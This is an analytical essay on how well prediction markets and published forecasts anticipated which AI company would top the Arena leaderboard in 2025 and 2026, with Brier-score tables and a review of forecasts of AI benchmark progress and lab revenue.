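The nearest thing to a repeated test comes from Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on who will top the Arena leaderboard at the end of each month. On Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, or for neither (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Arena turns these votes into ratings with methods such as the Bradley–Terry model, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). That model applies the logistic formula from contest theory to the difference between two ratings.

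The markets therefore test who leads in users' preferences over a few weeks, not who reaches a milestone first. The leads can also be tiny. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 11 points ahead of the second-placed model, also Google's, which on Arena's scale means that users with a preference would choose Carbon over it about 51.6% of the time.

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the winners of Polymarket's monthly markets on the best AI model. Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won from February to September, and Google won again in October. OpenAI won none of these 15 months, though it probably used the most compute.

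The next table scores some simple forecasts on the 14 months from September 2025. Each forecast covers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.80 | −1.61 |
| Shares of the compute used in December 2025 | 0.78 | −1.52 |
| Last month's winner is certain to win again | 0.29 | minus infinity |
| 85% for last month's winner, the rest divided equally | 0.26 | −0.61 |

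Forecasts based on compute shares were only slightly more accurate than equal chances, and giving last month's winner an 85% chance was far more accurate than either. The 85% was chosen with hindsight, but anything from 75% to 90% would have given a Brier score of 0.26 or 0.27. The compute forecasts also rely on hindsight, because their figures come from the middle of the period and were not available to anyone forecasting the earlier months.

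These 14 months provide much less evidence than 14 separate races would. Kalshi's contracts name individual models, and only three won in the 11 months from August 2025 to June 2026: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 (counting its "thinking" version as the same model). The lead passed from one company to another only twice. Last month's winner is a good guess mainly because a month is often too short for a rival to release something better.

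### What the traders expected

Prices from several weeks before a deadline show whether traders could do more than bet on the current leader. *Prediction markets* (Kubinec, 2025) reports several prices from the end of 2025, and CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026) gives those for 15 June. The other prices come from Polymarket's listings.

| Month decided | Date of the price | Favourite | Winner |
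|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | after Gemini 3's release in November | Google, over 91% | Google |
| March 2026 | late December | Google, 74% | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | mid-January | Google, 79% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | late December | Google, 65% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | mid-May | Anthropic, 70% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | 15 June | Anthropic, 90% | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | mid-June | Anthropic, 84% | Anthropic |

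In every row, the favourite was the company already in front, so traders were right only when the lead lasted. In mid-January, traders in *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* gave Anthropic a 3.6% chance, which put it fourth, behind xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic took the lead less than a month later. That forecast has a Brier score of 1.57, worse than the 0.83 that the compute shares would have scored as a forecast.

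Traders did much better once Anthropic was ahead. About six weeks before each deadline, prices scored 0.14 in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* and 0.035 in its *Which company has best AI model end of July?* Based on one early price for each of the three months, the traders averaged 0.58. A forecaster who was always certain that the current leader would stay ahead would have averaged 0.67. The traders did better than that only because they were less than certain in March, when they were wrong.

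Traders in earlier markets also failed to predict changes in the lead. On 3 January 2025, according to Mousterou (2025), they gave Google an 83% chance of leading at the end of that month and xAI a 1% chance. Polyguana's *Will OpenAI have the top AI model on February 28?* records that xAI led by the end of February. Kubinec describes a Kalshi market, opened in November 2024, on who would lead at the end of 2025. ChatGPT began as the clear favourite and xAI's Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March, but Google won.

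Trading well in these markets depends partly on reading the rules. Raab (2025) reports in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* that a day trader noticed others misreading a ranking site around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. He put $4,500 on Google and made $10,000 within hours. The rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* award a tie to the company that comes first alphabetically. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but every model Kalshi had listed lost because the top-ranked model wasn't among them.

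The choice of leaderboard also affects whether a forecast counts as correct. State of AI Report (2026) counts its forecast that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard as correct, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web-development board in July. But no Chinese company won any of the 15 monthly markets, which use Arena's text board.

### Forecasting the leader a year ahead

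A year allows more time for investment to have an effect. In April 2025, Manifold's traders gave OpenAI a 32% chance of leading the AGI race at the end of the year, followed by Google at 17%, Anthropic at 14% and xAI at 10%. The question's creator planned to choose the winner by personally judging the quality of the models. If we use Arena instead, Google won and the forecast scores 0.84, slightly better than the 0.89 for equal chances among the nine options. The score would be 0.90 if the creator chose Anthropic and 0.54 if the creator chose OpenAI.

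In November 2023, one trader argued that all the major companies had enough computing power, so the winner would be whoever had the best ideas and engineering. He expected OpenAI's engineers to remain the best at both, and many of them were then threatening to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI did not finish 2025 in first place, at least on Arena, but he may still have been right that ideas and engineering would matter most.

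*Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, an early 2026 forecast by the company FutureSearch, explicitly weighed resources against other advantages. It ranked five developers from first to fifth in each of five areas.

| Developer | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
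| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average, but the author picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026, giving more weight to talent and to the use of AI in research. Anthropic ranks ahead of Google only if each of those two areas counts more than 1.75 times as much as each of the others. The author expected that a lab whose AI sped up its own research would gain a decisive advantage, and that a shortage of data and compute wouldn't slow Anthropic much.

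The compute ranking is doubtful. FutureSearch put Anthropic last and OpenAI fourth partly because they use other companies' chips. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute the five companies were using in December 2025 put OpenAI first and xAI last. If we use that ranking instead and keep the other ranks the same, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all average 2.2. The case for picking Anthropic despite its resources therefore depends on measuring resources by what a company owns rather than what it uses.

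Arena's rankings so far only partly support the pick. Anthropic led at the end of every month from February to September, but Google led at the end of October and held the top three places on 24 November. On that day, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97% chance of leading at the end of November, and a Google model was also the favourite in Kalshi's December market. Anthropic would probably lose if the forecast were judged by users' votes alone. But FutureSearch was forecasting the overall quality of each company's AI systems, and Arena's text board doesn't measure how well they do long programming tasks or research.

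Anthropic's spending on compute grew several-fold during 2026, so its long lead doesn't show that compute was unimportant. FutureSearch gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score. A forecaster who was 40% sure that Anthropic would win could have published the same pick as one who was 95% sure, but a loss would count much more against the second.

### Progress was easier to forecast than revenue

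AI Digest asked people at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 how far AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
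| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exact, and the largest error on a test was 20 percentage points. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. The survey's starting figure for revenue was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even an up-to-date figure, combined with the high end of the growth rates people suggested, would have given a forecast of only about $19 billion. Investors' money and customers' payments fund the race, so anyone who expected budgets to follow the median revenue forecast would have underestimated how much the leaders could spend.

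Respondents to the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.50 for answering 50% every time. This is weak evidence of poor judgement, because there were only three questions and the 30% forecast accounts for most of the error.

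AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 participants answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 275 answered afterwards. The announcement raised the highest known FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so later forecasters could beat earlier ones on that question without being more skilful.

None of these questions was about which developer would lead. The revenue question came closest, but it covered three companies' combined revenue, so a participant could have predicted the total exactly and still had the companies in the wrong order.
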